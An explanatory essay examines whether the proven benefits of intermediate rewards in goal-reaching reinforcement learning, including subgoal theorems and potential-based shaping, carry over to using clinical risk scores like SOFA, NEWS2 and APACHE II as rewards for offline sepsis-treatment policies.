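# Intermediate rewards in goal-reaching reinforcement learning, and whether their benefits carry over to clinical risk scores

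## Rewards, goals and clinical risk scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from experience which decisions earn the most reward. In many tasks the natural reward comes late, such as when a robot either reaches a door or fails to, or when a board game ends in a win or a loss. Agents often learn such tasks faster if their designers also reward them for progress, such as picking up the key before opening the door. A reward that comes only when the episode ends is called a terminal reward, and any earlier reward meant to mark progress is called an intermediate reward.

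Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried the same methods on hospital records, hoping to learn better ways to dose drugs for critically ill patients. Here the late reward is survival. To mark progress, many researchers include a risk score in the reward at each step. A risk score is a number computed from a patient's measurements that summarises severity of illness or risk of death.

The case for using clinical risk scores as intermediate rewards relies on experience with mazes, games and robots. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a critique of treatment policies learned from hospital records, states that "Incorporating intermediate reward is shown to be beneficial in goal-reaching RL". It cites *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021), which proved that under certain conditions such rewards reduce the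 computation needed to find a route to the goal. The next sentence in *Position* says that clinical risk scores generally serve as the intermediate rewards in treatment applications, and two formulas follow, one using the SOFA score and the other NEWS2. *Position* gives no argument connecting the benefit in the first sentence to the risk scores in the second. This is a passing remark, though, in a paper that is mostly a warning, and whose 17,550 evaluation experiments showed, among other things, that changing the reward changed which algorithm performed best.

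Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023) took a similar step in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained an agent to choose ventilator settings. They note that a terminal reward alone is known to work poorly, citing a 1994 paper by Mataric, and go directly to a reward based on a third score, APACHE II.

Intermediate rewards in a maze and in intensive care may have little in common beyond the name. Whether the benefit carries over depends on whether a clinical risk score shares the properties that make subgoals speed up learning in mazes and games.

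### States, actions and values

In a simple example, an agent starts on square 1 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, with the exit at square 5. It can step left or right, but a step left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Its position is the state, the step it chooses is the action, and the move from one state to the next is a transition. Entering square 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The reward is called sparse because all other steps earn nothing. Researchers call a model with these parts a Markov decision process. Its main assumption is that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

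One more part is the discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from square 1 to the exit receives its only reward on the fourth step, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, and its value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s under that policy. For the straight walk, the values of squares 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. On square 3, the Q-value is 0.9 for stepping right and 0.729 for stepping left. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state, which in this corridor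 means always stepping right.

The agent does not start out with these values. Given a map of the corridor, a computer can find them by value iteration. It sets all values to zero, then sweeps over every state repeatedly, replacing each state's value with the highest possible sum of the immediate reward and γ times the next state's value. The first sweep finds the value of square 4, the second finds that of square 3, and the fourth finds that of square 1.

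Without a map, the agent can use Q-learning, which Kondrup and colleagues describe as the most common method in healthcare applications. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed, where the learning rate α sets how far:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose α is 0.5 and all the estimates begin at zero. The first time the agent walks to the exit, only Q(4, right) changes, rising to 0.5, because every earlier step earned no reward and led to a square whose estimates were still zero. On the second walk, Q(3, right) rises to 0.225. If the agent walks straight to the exit each time, the estimate at square 1 does not change until the fourth walk.

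If the exit now opens only with a key from square 3, and picking up the key gives a reward of 1, the state has to include whether the agent holds the key. Two sweeps of value iteration are then enough to give the agent the right direction at every step of its route, since it is never more than two steps from the next reward. In a similar example from Zhai and colleagues, on a four-by-four grid with walls, value iteration takes eight sweeps with a reward at the exit alone and three with rewards at two checkpoints as well. They call a Q-function successful if its greedy policy leads from the start to the goal, and their theorems are about how many sweeps it takes to get one.

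The agent can pick up the key only once per episode, as those theorems assume. A rewarded state that the agent can visit at most once is called a one-way intermediate state. If the designer instead gave a reward of 1 for every arrival on square 3, an agent standing there could get a return of about 4.7 by stepping away and back forever, compared with 0.9 for walking out, so the best policy would never reach the exit.

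### Why a reward at the end is hard to learn from

Exploration is part of the difficulty, because an agent cannot learn from a reward it has never received. In the five-square corridor (without the key), an agent that steps left and right at random needs 20 steps on average to reach the exit. With fifty squares it needs 2,450. If every step left instead sends the agent back to square 1, the averages become 30 steps for five squares and roughly 10¹⁵ for fifty. An intermediate reward halfway along gives the agent something to learn from much sooner.

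After an agent finds the reward, it still has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it, a problem called credit assignment. In the corridor, repetition is enough, because the reward's influence moves back one square per walk. Credit assignment is much harder when a long series of varied decisions leads to a single reward. If doctors choose among 25 dose combinations on 18 occasions, a patient could receive any of about 10²⁵ courses of treatment, and the terminal reward is one number for the entire course.

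Clinical outcomes also depend on chance, unlike those in the corridor. Patients can die after good treatment and survive bad treatment, so the return varies widely even under one fixed policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) covers 17,898 people with sepsis, of whom 2,315 died. Suppose the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, as several researchers have chosen. Ignoring discounting, the returns in such a group have a standard deviation of about 67, while a policy that saved one more patient in every hundred would raise the average return by 2. A trial would need around 9,000 patients under each policy for that difference to be even twice its standard error.

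Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, make the same criticism more generally, saying that a reward of this kind makes an agent need more data and makes credit assignment harder. They add that it excludes secondary aims such as shorter stays or cheaper treatment.

The motive for looking beyond survival is therefore sound. But an intermediate reward makes credit assignment easier and reduces variance only to the extent that it predicts the final outcome. The key in the corridor is a very good predictor, since the agent can't get out without it. How well a risk score predicts the outcome has to be tested with clinical data.

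### Learning from records: the sepsis task

The agent in the corridor can learn by trial and error, but an agent that dosed patients this way would put them at risk. Most medical work therefore uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm has to find a policy from a fixed set of recorded decisions, without new trials. Each record includes the state before the decision, the reward and the state after it.

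This causes a problem with the "max" in the Q-learning formula. If doctors never gave a certain dose to patients in a certain state, the estimated value of that dose is a guess, and taking the maximum favours guesses that are too high. Riachi and colleagues cite work by Fujimoto and others showing that this can happen even when the records come from an optimal policy. Offline algorithms therefore either keep the learned policy close to the recorded decisions or lower the estimates for actions that are rare in the data.

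Intermediate rewards also have fewer uses in offline learning. In a maze, they help partly by drawing the agent towards places it would otherwise seldom visit. An agent learning from a fixed set of records cannot explore, and no reward function can add a treatment that the doctors did not try. Intermediate rewards can still help with credit assignment and reduce variance, and they may save computation.

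The usual test case is sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but there is no settled answer in the medical literature on how much of each an individual patient should get. The patient records come from MIMIC-III, an open database covering 61,532 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

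Raghu and colleagues took the patients in it who had a suspected infection and signs of organ failure, and cut each record into windows of four hours, from up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis until 48 hours after. That makes 18 steps at most. The state is a list of 48 numbers, among them age, vital signs, laboratory results and fluid output. The action is a pair of dose levels, one for fluids and one for vasopressors, with five levels each and so 25 combinations. Level 0 means none of the drug, and the other four levels divide the non-zero doses into quartiles. Luo and colleagues, who follow the same scheme with a somewhat different set of patients and variables, give these limits:

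| Level | Intravenous fluid in the four-hour window (ml) | Vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | up to 50 | up to 0.08 |
| 2 | over 50, up to 180 | over 0.08, up to 0.22 |
| 3 | over 180, up to 530 | over 0.22, up to 0.45 |
| 4 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The grid is coarse at high volumes, where 600 ml and three litres count as the same action. The records also cover the grid unevenly. In Luo and colleagues' training data, the most common of the 25 combinations accounts for 14 per cent of all steps, and five others each account for less than 0.25 per cent.

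At the last step the agent receives a positive reward if the patient survived and a negative one if not. This step only loosely resembles the exit of the corridor, because the record stops at most 48 hours after onset, whereas the outcome is death at any time before leaving hospital or, in an influential 2018 study by Komorowski and colleagues, within 90 days. The last step is therefore seldom a "goal state" in the sense of the maze; it is where the data end, labelled with an outcome observed later. Luo and colleagues replaced 90-day mortality with in-hospital mortality to tie the outcome more closely to the recorded treatment, which shortens the delay between the two but does not eliminate it.

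Zhai and colleagues also assume that an action taken in a given state always has the same result, and that the agent can reach the goal from every state. But patients given the same dose respond differently, and for some of them no dose of fluid or vasopressor would be enough.

### What SOFA, NEWS2 and APACHE II were built for

The sepsis task uses SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, in two ways even when it isn't the reward. A score of 2 or more is part of the definition of sepsis used to select patients for the data, and the score is one of the 48 numbers in Raghu and colleagues' state.

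Vincent, Moreno and colleagues (1996) published the SOFA score on behalf of a European working group in *The SOFA (Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment) score to describe organ dysfunction/failure*. The score gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (lungs, circulation, liver, blood clotting, kidneys and nervous system), for a total of 0 to 24, where higher is worse. According to *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019), participants at a 1994 consensus meeting wanted to describe organ failure objectively over time, in groups of patients or in individuals. They did not aim to predict who would die, although they accepted that any measure of organ failure must have some association with death.

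Of the three scores, SOFA has the original purpose closest to what a step-by-step reward requires, since clinicians can repeat it and track how it changes. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* gives the usual interval as a day, whereas the sepsis task recomputes the score every four hours. MDCalc, a publisher of clinical calculators, raises a stronger objection in its guidance, which states that SOFA does not show whether a therapy has succeeded or failed and that doctors should not let it influence treatment. This is a strict position, given that the same guidance recommends SOFA for tracking disease and gathering data in clinical trials. But a reward based on SOFA does conflict with that advice, because it judges each treatment decision by how the score changes.

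*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) revised the score for the first time in thirty years, using data from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. The new version includes newer drugs and devices for supporting organs and changes some of the cut-offs. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* reports that 11 per cent of patients score higher on the new version than on the old one, while others score lower. The treatment policies of Raghu and colleagues and of Luo and colleagues predate the revision, so an agent trained with the new score could receive different rewards for the same recorded events.

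Staff on general wards and in ambulances use NEWS2 to catch deterioration early and summon the right people. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the rules. Staff give 0 to 3 points to each of six observations: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. They add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, so the total runs from 0 to 20. A total of 1 to 4 calls for assessment by a nurse, 5 or 6 for an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or an acute team nurse, and 7 or more for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. A 3 on any single observation also calls for urgent review.

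The steps between these thresholds have no such meaning. Going from 4 to 5 changes who comes to the bedside and going from 5 to 6 does not, yet a reward proportional to the score changes by the same amount in both cases. The Royal College of Physicians recommends observations at least every hour once the total reaches 5, and continuous monitoring from 7, so for sicker patients a four-hour window combines readings that the ward would act on separately. The College also recommends following the score's trend during both recovery and decline, which supports using it to mark progress. But it stresses that the score should aid clinical judgement, not replace it, and that concern about a patient should override a reassuring total.

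APACHE II is the oldest of the three scores and the least like a running measure of progress. In *APACHE II*, Knaus, Draper and colleagues (1985) combined 12 routine physiological measurements with points for age and chronic health into a score from 0 to 71, and checked it against hospital deaths among 5,815 intensive care admissions at 13 hospitals. The measurements include temperature, blood pressure, heart rate, blood acidity, sodium, potassium and creatinine. According to *Predictive Value of SMART-COP for Adverse Outcomes in Older ICU Patients*, clinicians take the worst value of each from the first 24 hours in intensive care. According to the Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System*, the chronic health points count only conditions that preceded the admission.

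All this suits the purpose of Knaus and colleagues, who wanted to sort patients by prognosis so that investigators could compare therapies or hospitals on patients who were equally ill to begin with. In such a comparison, the score describes how ill patients are at the start, and survival is the outcome. Kondrup and colleagues instead used changes in the score to judge how well the ventilator settings were working. They dropped age, previous health and three of the measurements, and recalculated the rest every four hours. Their records did not contain a new value of every variable for each four-hour window. Where between 30 and 95 per cent of a variable's values were missing, they carried the last known value forward up to a time limit, so part of the score could stay the same for hours because nobody had repeated the test.

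## Proofs that intermediate rewards speed up goal-reaching

*Position* bases its remark about intermediate rewards on theorems by Zhai and colleagues, which apply to a narrow class of tasks. In these tasks, the agent always starts in the same state, each action has a fixed result, and the reward for a step depends only on the state it leads to. The agent also has a complete model of the environment, so it doesn't need to explore and can find a successful Q-function by value iteration, starting with all values at zero.

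### A reward at the goal alone

Let B be the terminal reward, and let d be the distance from a state s to the goal, counted as the smallest possible number of steps. If there are no other rewards, the value of s after k sweeps is

Vₖ(s) = γᵈ⁻¹B if d ≤ k, and 0 if d > k.

Zhai and colleagues prove this by induction. The first sweep gives B to every state one step from the goal and leaves the rest at zero, as the formula requires. Suppose the formula holds after k sweeps. A state at distance k + 1 has a neighbour at distance k, whose value is γᵏ⁻¹B, and none closer to the goal. The next sweep discounts this value and gives the state γᵏB, which fits the formula. States closer to the goal keep their values, and states further away stay at zero because all their neighbours were at zero.

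The greedy policy follows from the same formula. From a state at distance d, a step towards the goal is worth γᵈ⁻¹B once d sweeps are complete. Any other step is worth at most γᵈB, because it leaves the agent at least d steps away. The agent therefore gets one step closer with each move, along a shortest path. If the start is D steps from the goal, finding this path takes D sweeps. With fewer sweeps, every action at the start has value zero, so the agent reaches the goal only by chance.

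### Subgoals that every route must pass

Zhai and colleagues then add one-way intermediate states, each with the same reward, b. In what they call the single-path setting, every route to the goal passes through all of these states in the same order. The only one of their seven example tasks that fits this setting is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to fetch keys before opening doors.

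After k sweeps, the value of a state is now a sum with one term for each reward ahead within k steps. A reward at distance d contributes its size times γᵈ⁻¹. Since every route passes through the next subgoal, a step towards it also brings the agent closer to all the later rewards. Such a step increases every term, and no other step increases any of them. The agent can therefore choose the right direction as soon as the sweeps have carried the next subgoal's reward back to its state, even if the terminal reward has not yet affected its values. It can't turn back for a reward it has already collected, because the subgoals are one-way.

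The number of sweeps therefore only has to match the longest gap:

k ≥ max{D(start, first subgoal), D(first subgoal, second subgoal), …, D(last subgoal, goal)}

On the earlier four-by-four grid, the two checkpoints divide the eight-step route into stretches of three, two and three steps, so three sweeps are enough. The agent still takes the shortest path.

The saving depends on where the subgoals are, not on the size of the rewards, which only have to be positive. On a route of 50 steps, placing nine subgoals five steps apart reduces the number of sweeps from 50 to 5, while placing them on the last nine squares before the goal reduces it only to 41.

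### Several routes to the goal

Most of the games that Zhai and colleagues list can be won in more than one way. In Pacman, the agent can eat the food in any order. In Dota 2, a team battle game, it has to destroy three towers along one of several roads before it can attack the enemy's base. Zhai and colleagues call this the multi-path setting. Each route passes through at least a certain number of one-way intermediate states, but different routes may pass through different ones. An ordinary maze fits neither setting, because the agent can walk back to any square. Go doesn't fit either, because it is unclear what would count as a subgoal. The games that do fit are only loose illustrations, since they involve chance and rewards of different sizes.

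When several routes lead to the goal, the nearest subgoal can be on a detour. Suppose the agent is at a fork, with γ = 0.9 and b = 1. The shorter branch reaches the goal in four steps with no reward on the way. The longer branch takes seven steps, with subgoals after one, three and five. Two sweeps are enough for the agent to follow the longer branch all the way, because no gap on it is longer than two steps. The goal does not affect the value of the shorter branch until the fourth sweep. Once the values converge, the shorter branch is worth 0.729B and the longer one about 2.47 + 0.531B, so the agent prefers the shorter branch only if B is above about 12.5.

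In the multi-path setting, intermediate rewards let the agent reach the goal after less computation, but it may learn a longer route. If the terminal reward is too small, the agent will keep to that route no matter how many sweeps it has. It still reaches the goal whatever the ratio of B to b, because there are finitely many intermediate rewards and it can collect each only once.

Two theorems describe when the agent heads for the nearest subgoal and when it heads for the goal. Both assume that subgoals are at least h steps from each other and from the goal.

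Theorem 4.3 covers states from which every route to the goal passes another subgoal. If B/b lies within certain bounds, the greedy policy leads to the nearest subgoal as soon as the number of sweeps equals the distance to it, and further sweeps do not change this. The bounds depend on γ and h:

- if γ + γʰ ≤ 1, the ratio B/b must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γʰ);
- if γ + γʰ > 1, it must lie between 1/(1 − γʰ) and (1 − γ)/γ¹⁺ʰ.

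The second condition contains a mistake. It assumes that γ + γʰ > 1, but the lower bound is smaller than the upper bound only if γ¹⁺ʰ < (1 − γ)(1 − γʰ), which simplifies to γ + γʰ < 1. With γ = 0.9 and h = 3, for example, the ratio would have to be both above 3.69 and below 0.15. The mistake is also in the proof, since the appendix to the 2022 journal version states that γ + γʰ > 1 makes the interval well defined.

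The theorem therefore holds only where γ + γʰ ≤ 1. This requires subgoals to be at least 22 steps apart at γ = 0.9, and at least 459 at γ = 0.99. Part of the second argument still works when γ + γʰ is below 1, and together the two arguments allow any ratio of terminal reward to subgoal reward up to (1 − γ)/γ¹⁺ʰ. With γ = 0.9 and h = 22, that limit is only about 1.13, so the terminal reward could be only slightly larger than the reward for a subgoal.

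Without the restriction, an agent may pass over the nearest subgoal. Suppose that one subgoal is one step away with little beyond it, and another is two steps away and begins a long series of subgoals three steps apart. At γ = 0.9 the series is worth up to 3.3b, so the agent heads for the series instead. Zhai and colleagues point out that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and their agents reached the goal in a maze whose shortest route was only 12 steps. When closely spaced subgoals lie on several routes, however, the evidence for a benefit comes from experiments, not from this theorem.

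Theorem 4.4 applies once the agent can reach the goal without passing another subgoal. Let d be the distance to the goal and m the distance to the nearest subgoal. The greedy policy takes the shortest path to the goal after d sweeps if d − m < h − 1 and

- d − m < ln[(1 − γʰ)B/b] / ln(1/γ), when B/b < 1/(1 − γʰ);
- d − m < ln[B/(b + γʰB)] / ln(1/γ), when B/b is at least 1/(1 − γʰ).

A larger terminal reward lets the agent ignore subgoals when it is further from the goal. With γ = 0.9 and h = 22, the goal has to be at least one step nearer than the nearest subgoal if B equals b, but it can be up to 11 steps further away than that subgoal if B is five times b. However, a ratio of five is far above the limit of 1.13 in Theorem 4.3, so a designer who wants both guarantees has little room to choose the ratio.

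With a terminal reward alone, there is no such conflict. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, in tasks of limited length where the agent either succeeds or fails, a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 has the highest possible chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest average path. *STO-RL* (2026) tries to recover this preference for short routes while still rewarding subgoals in offline learning. A language model orders the subgoals, and the agent's reward is the discounted change in a measure of its progress through them. If γ is above (T − 1)/T, where T is the number of steps, each step without progress has a negative reward, so the shorter of two successful routes has the higher return. The proof shows which route the agent prefers, but not that the agent learns faster.

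### Rewards that the agent can collect again

All these results on subgoals need one-way states. Zhai and colleagues' Example 4.5 shows what can happen without them. On a grid of four squares, the exit is worth 10, and a square next to it is worth 100 each time the agent enters it. The agent can re-enter that square by walking into the wall, so with γ = 0.9, the greedy policy stays there from the first sweep onwards.

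The figure for the example leaves the square's value at 100. The paper's update rule should raise it to 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190 after the second sweep, then to 271, and eventually to nearly 1,000. Leaving for the exit is worth 10 throughout, so staying has the higher value in both cases, and under the update rule its advantage grows with each sweep.

A much smaller reward would have the same effect. Staying forever is worth b/(1 − γ), so the agent stays whenever b is greater than (1 − γ)B. In the example, that is any reward above 1. With γ = 0.99, it would be any reward above a hundredth of the terminal reward. Zhai and colleagues recommend keeping such rewards small compared with the terminal reward. They note that a well-known Dota 2 agent's rewards follow this pattern, with 5 for winning, at least 2.25 for destroying a tower, and 0.006 for gaining gold, which the agent can do repeatedly.

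*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly distinguishes one-time bonuses from repeated ones. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can still change which route the agent prefers, but a bonus repeated at each step is worse because it can encourage the agent to prolong the episode.

A patient can improve, relapse and improve again, so a low SOFA score is not a one-way state. A reward for having a low score is therefore closer to Example 4.5 than to the subgoals in the theorems. The sepsis task lasts at most 18 steps, so an agent cannot collect this reward forever, but it can still collect it at nearly every step before the outcome counts.

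Zhai and colleagues also leave random transitions, negative rewards, intermediate rewards of unequal size, and the tightness of their bounds on B/b to future work. The first three all arise with risk scores. Patients respond unpredictably to the same dose, and a reward based on the change in a score is negative when the patient gets worse and larger when the change is larger. For negative rewards, the paper gives only an example, in which the goal reward is 10 and the only route to it carries a penalty. A penalty of 1 does not deter the agent, but a penalty of 10 does.

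The theorems also measure computation, which does not limit the sepsis task. If the state includes the time step, 18 sweeps are enough to find the best policy for an 18-step task from the terminal reward alone, even with random transitions, so reducing them to five or six would save very little.

### Savings in experience

For hospital records, it matters more whether intermediate rewards reduce the number of cases an agent has to learn from, but there is less theory on this. Reward shaping means adding rewards to a task's original reward to guide learning. According to the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most guarantees about shaping are that the added rewards leave the task's solution unchanged. The review finds only partial analyses of whether shaping helps.

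The oldest of these proofs is in Laud and DeJong's *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), which defines a reward horizon as roughly the number of decisions an agent makes before it gets reliable feedback. A task has a reward horizon of H if looking H steps ahead is enough to find the best next action in every state that the optimal policy visits. The gap between the best policy's return and its rivals' over those H steps must also be large compared with the random variation in returns. The five-square corridor has a reward horizon of four steps, or two with the key on square 3.

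Laud and DeJong then construct an algorithm that uses a short horizon. From each new state, it tries every possible H-step plan enough times to tell which is best. It then treats that state as known and moves on to the states that follow. The number of episodes it needs does not depend on the total number of states. It grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states that matter for a good policy, which they call the critical region, but exponentially with H. With 25 actions that each have a fixed result, there are 25 one-step plans, 625 two-step plans, and about 10²⁵ eighteen-step plans.

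If a risk score could reduce the horizon of the sepsis task from 18 steps to one or two, learning would be much faster. But this would require the best dose to be recognisable from the change in the score over the next four or eight hours. The theorem assumes this medical claim and does not prove it.

In their experiment, they trained a simulated two-legged walker with ordinary Q-learning, in episodes of about 30 actions, and varied only how promptly it received the shaping reward. With a reward after every action, the walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes. It took 2,700 episodes when they gave the average reward every five actions, 4,500 when they gave it every fifteen, and 7,000 without shaping. The experiment has a similar limitation, however: they used the best shaping function from their earlier work, so it measures how much learning slows when a good shaping reward is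 delayed. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same relation between horizon and speed in a gridworld with random transitions. Littman (2022) and co-authors later turned the idea into a design rule that rewards should make the best action easy to distinguish from the others and shorten the horizon.

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result that also allows random transitions. They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses over T episodes by not yet following the best policy. The designer supplies a rough guess, Ṽ(s), of each state's value under the best policy, V*(s). The guess may be wrong, but a single factor β ≥ 1 must satisfy V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state.

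Their algorithm builds on a standard method that adds a bonus to actions the agent has seldom tried. It shrinks the bonus where Ṽ is low and caps the estimated value of each state s at βṼ(s). Suppose the best route from a fork is worth 0.8, and Ṽ is 0.3 for the state on the left. If β is 2, the estimate for turning left cannot exceed 0.6. After enough visits to the fork, the agent stops turning left and no longer explores states it can reach only that way. If β is 3, the cap is 0.9, which is above 0.8, so Ṽ alone does not rule out turning left.

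The main term in their bound on regret grows with the square root of the product of the number of states that remain after this pruning, the number of actions, and T. A second term grows only with the logarithm of T. The bound also depends less on the episode length, H, because the main term has a factor of H times β times the largest guess, where the standard bound has H². The benefit thus depends on how accurate the guess is and how many useless states there are to exclude. In simulated mazes, Gupta and colleagues found a large gain where half the maze led nowhere and a much smaller one in a single corridor.

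This is good evidence that rough prior knowledge can reduce the experience an agent needs, but it does not cover the way medical researchers use risk scores. The algorithm uses the guess Ṽ to direct exploration, never as a reward, and an agent that learns from hospital records cannot explore. The guess also has to allow for what the best treatment would achieve, whereas a risk score can at most reflect how patients fared under the treatment they received. If the guess is too low for some patients, and β is too small to make up for that, the algorithm could rule out the treatment that would have saved them. The proof makes further assumptions that are easier to meet: the agent knows the reward function, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and no state can occur at two different steps of an episode.

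A theorem in the thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) separates the effect of exploration from that of shaping. It concerns an artificial task whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂, and a shaping reward that the agent learns from its own experience. With both numbers at 20, the bounds on the expected number of samples are as follows:

| What the agent has besides the original reward | Samples |
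|---|---|
| nothing | at least 1,048,575 |
| learned shaping reward | at least 524,288 |
| exploration bonus | 840 |
| both | at most 42 |

The learned shaping reward helps little until the agent has succeeded once, but after that it removes nearly all the remaining work. Many patients in hospital records survive, so the agent has many successes to learn from at the start. The remaining benefit is better credit assignment, and its size in this theorem depends on the shaping reward identifying the right action at each step.

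### Rewards at each step or one total at the end

Developers of language models can grade each step of a model's reasoning or only the final answer, and this choice has led to a more direct comparison. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) compares a learner that observes the reward at every step with one that observes only the total for the whole episode. It proves that learning from totals is not inherently harder in terms of the data required, as long as certain coverage conditions hold, which roughly means that the data must include enough examples of the states and actions that the policies under consideration would lead to.

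*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches almost the same conclusion for agents that learn by trial and error, under a similar condition. But it also describes a class of problems in which a learner that observes only each episode's total reward needs at least e^Ω(d) episodes, which is exponential in the problem's dimension d. A learner that observes the reward at each step avoids this exponential growth.

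If the records cover the relevant treatments well, offline learning has less need for rewards at every step than the difficulty of credit assignment suggests. The sepsis records may not cover them well, because some dose combinations are rare and whole courses of treatment that rely on those combinations must be even rarer.

However, neither result supports using risk scores as intermediate rewards. In both papers, the rewards at each step add up to the total the agent should maximise, so observing them separately gives the learner more information about the same objective. Because changes in a SOFA score do not add up to survival, an agent that receives them as extra rewards maximises a different total.

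## Proofs about which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Maximising a different total need not change an agent's best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy as it was, however poor the designer's idea of progress. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For each step from s to s′, the agent then receives the discounted change in potential as an extra reward:

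F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. A policy is optimal under the original reward R exactly when it is optimal under R + F. Unlike the results of Zhai and colleagues, this theorem allows random transitions, negative rewards and states that the agent can revisit. But it does not cover how quickly an agent finds an optimal policy.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

If an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, shaping adds this to the return:

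[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

In the discounted sum of the extra rewards, every potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same discount and opposite signs, so the sum reduces to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. No action can affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

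A simple example has three states (a start, a middle room and an exit) and γ = 0.9. From the start, the agent can leave at once for a reward of 5, or walk to the middle room for no reward and then leave for a reward of 10. The designer chooses potentials that are badly wrong, with 4 for the start, −10 for the middle room and 0 for the exit.

| Route | Original return | Rewards with shaping | Return with shaping |
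|---|---|---|---|
| Start, exit | 5 | 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 | 1 |
| Start, middle room, exit | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 − 9 − 4 = −13, then 10 + 0 + 10 = 20 | −13 + 0.9 × 20 = 5 |

Both returns fall by 4, so the longer route is still better by 4. But the bad potentials could slow learning, because the agent loses 13 on its first step towards the middle room and has to discover the gain of 20 that follows.

Loops stop being worthwhile for the same reason. In the five-square corridor, a reward of 1 for every arrival on square 3 made it worthwhile to step away and back forever. If square 3 instead has a potential of 1 and the other squares have 0, arriving there gives a reward of 0.9 and leaving gives −1. From square 3, stepping away and back forever has a return of −1, and walking out has a return of −0.1. Walking out is therefore better by 0.9, the same as without shaping. Ng and his co-authors had such loops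 in mind, after a simulated bicycle had learned to ride in circles.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a proof of the theorem that also covers random transitions. The best policy's Q-function, Q*, satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets Q*(s, a) equal to the expected value of the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping gives the Bellman equation for the shaped task, whose solution is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, the best action does not change. Every other policy's values shift by the same amount, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is just as close to optimal without it.

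### Why other forms are not safe everywhere

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse: unless the designer knows more about the environment, no other form of added reward is sure to preserve the best policy. A comparison of two routes shows why. Suppose an agent in state s can go straight to the exit or go there by way of s′. An arbitrary extra reward F adds F(s, exit) to the direct route and F(s, s′) + γF(s′, exit) to the detour. If it favours the detour by 1, there is some environment in which the direct route was originally better by 0.5, and there the extra reward changes the best policy. The only way to prevent this for every pair of states is to make the two totals equal:

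F(s, s′) = F(s, exit) − γF(s′, exit)

Writing Φ(s) for −F(s, exit) turns the right-hand side into γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the potential-based form.

Extra rewards that are not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment. Zhai and colleagues' subgoal rewards, for example, preserve the shortest path when every route passes all the subgoals in the same order. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. But a designer has to know a good deal about how the task behaves to use this result. In the sepsis task, doctors do not know which doses are best or exactly how patients respond to them, so there is little basis for concluding that an extra reward that is not potential-based would leave the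 best policy unchanged.

### Leaving out the discount factor

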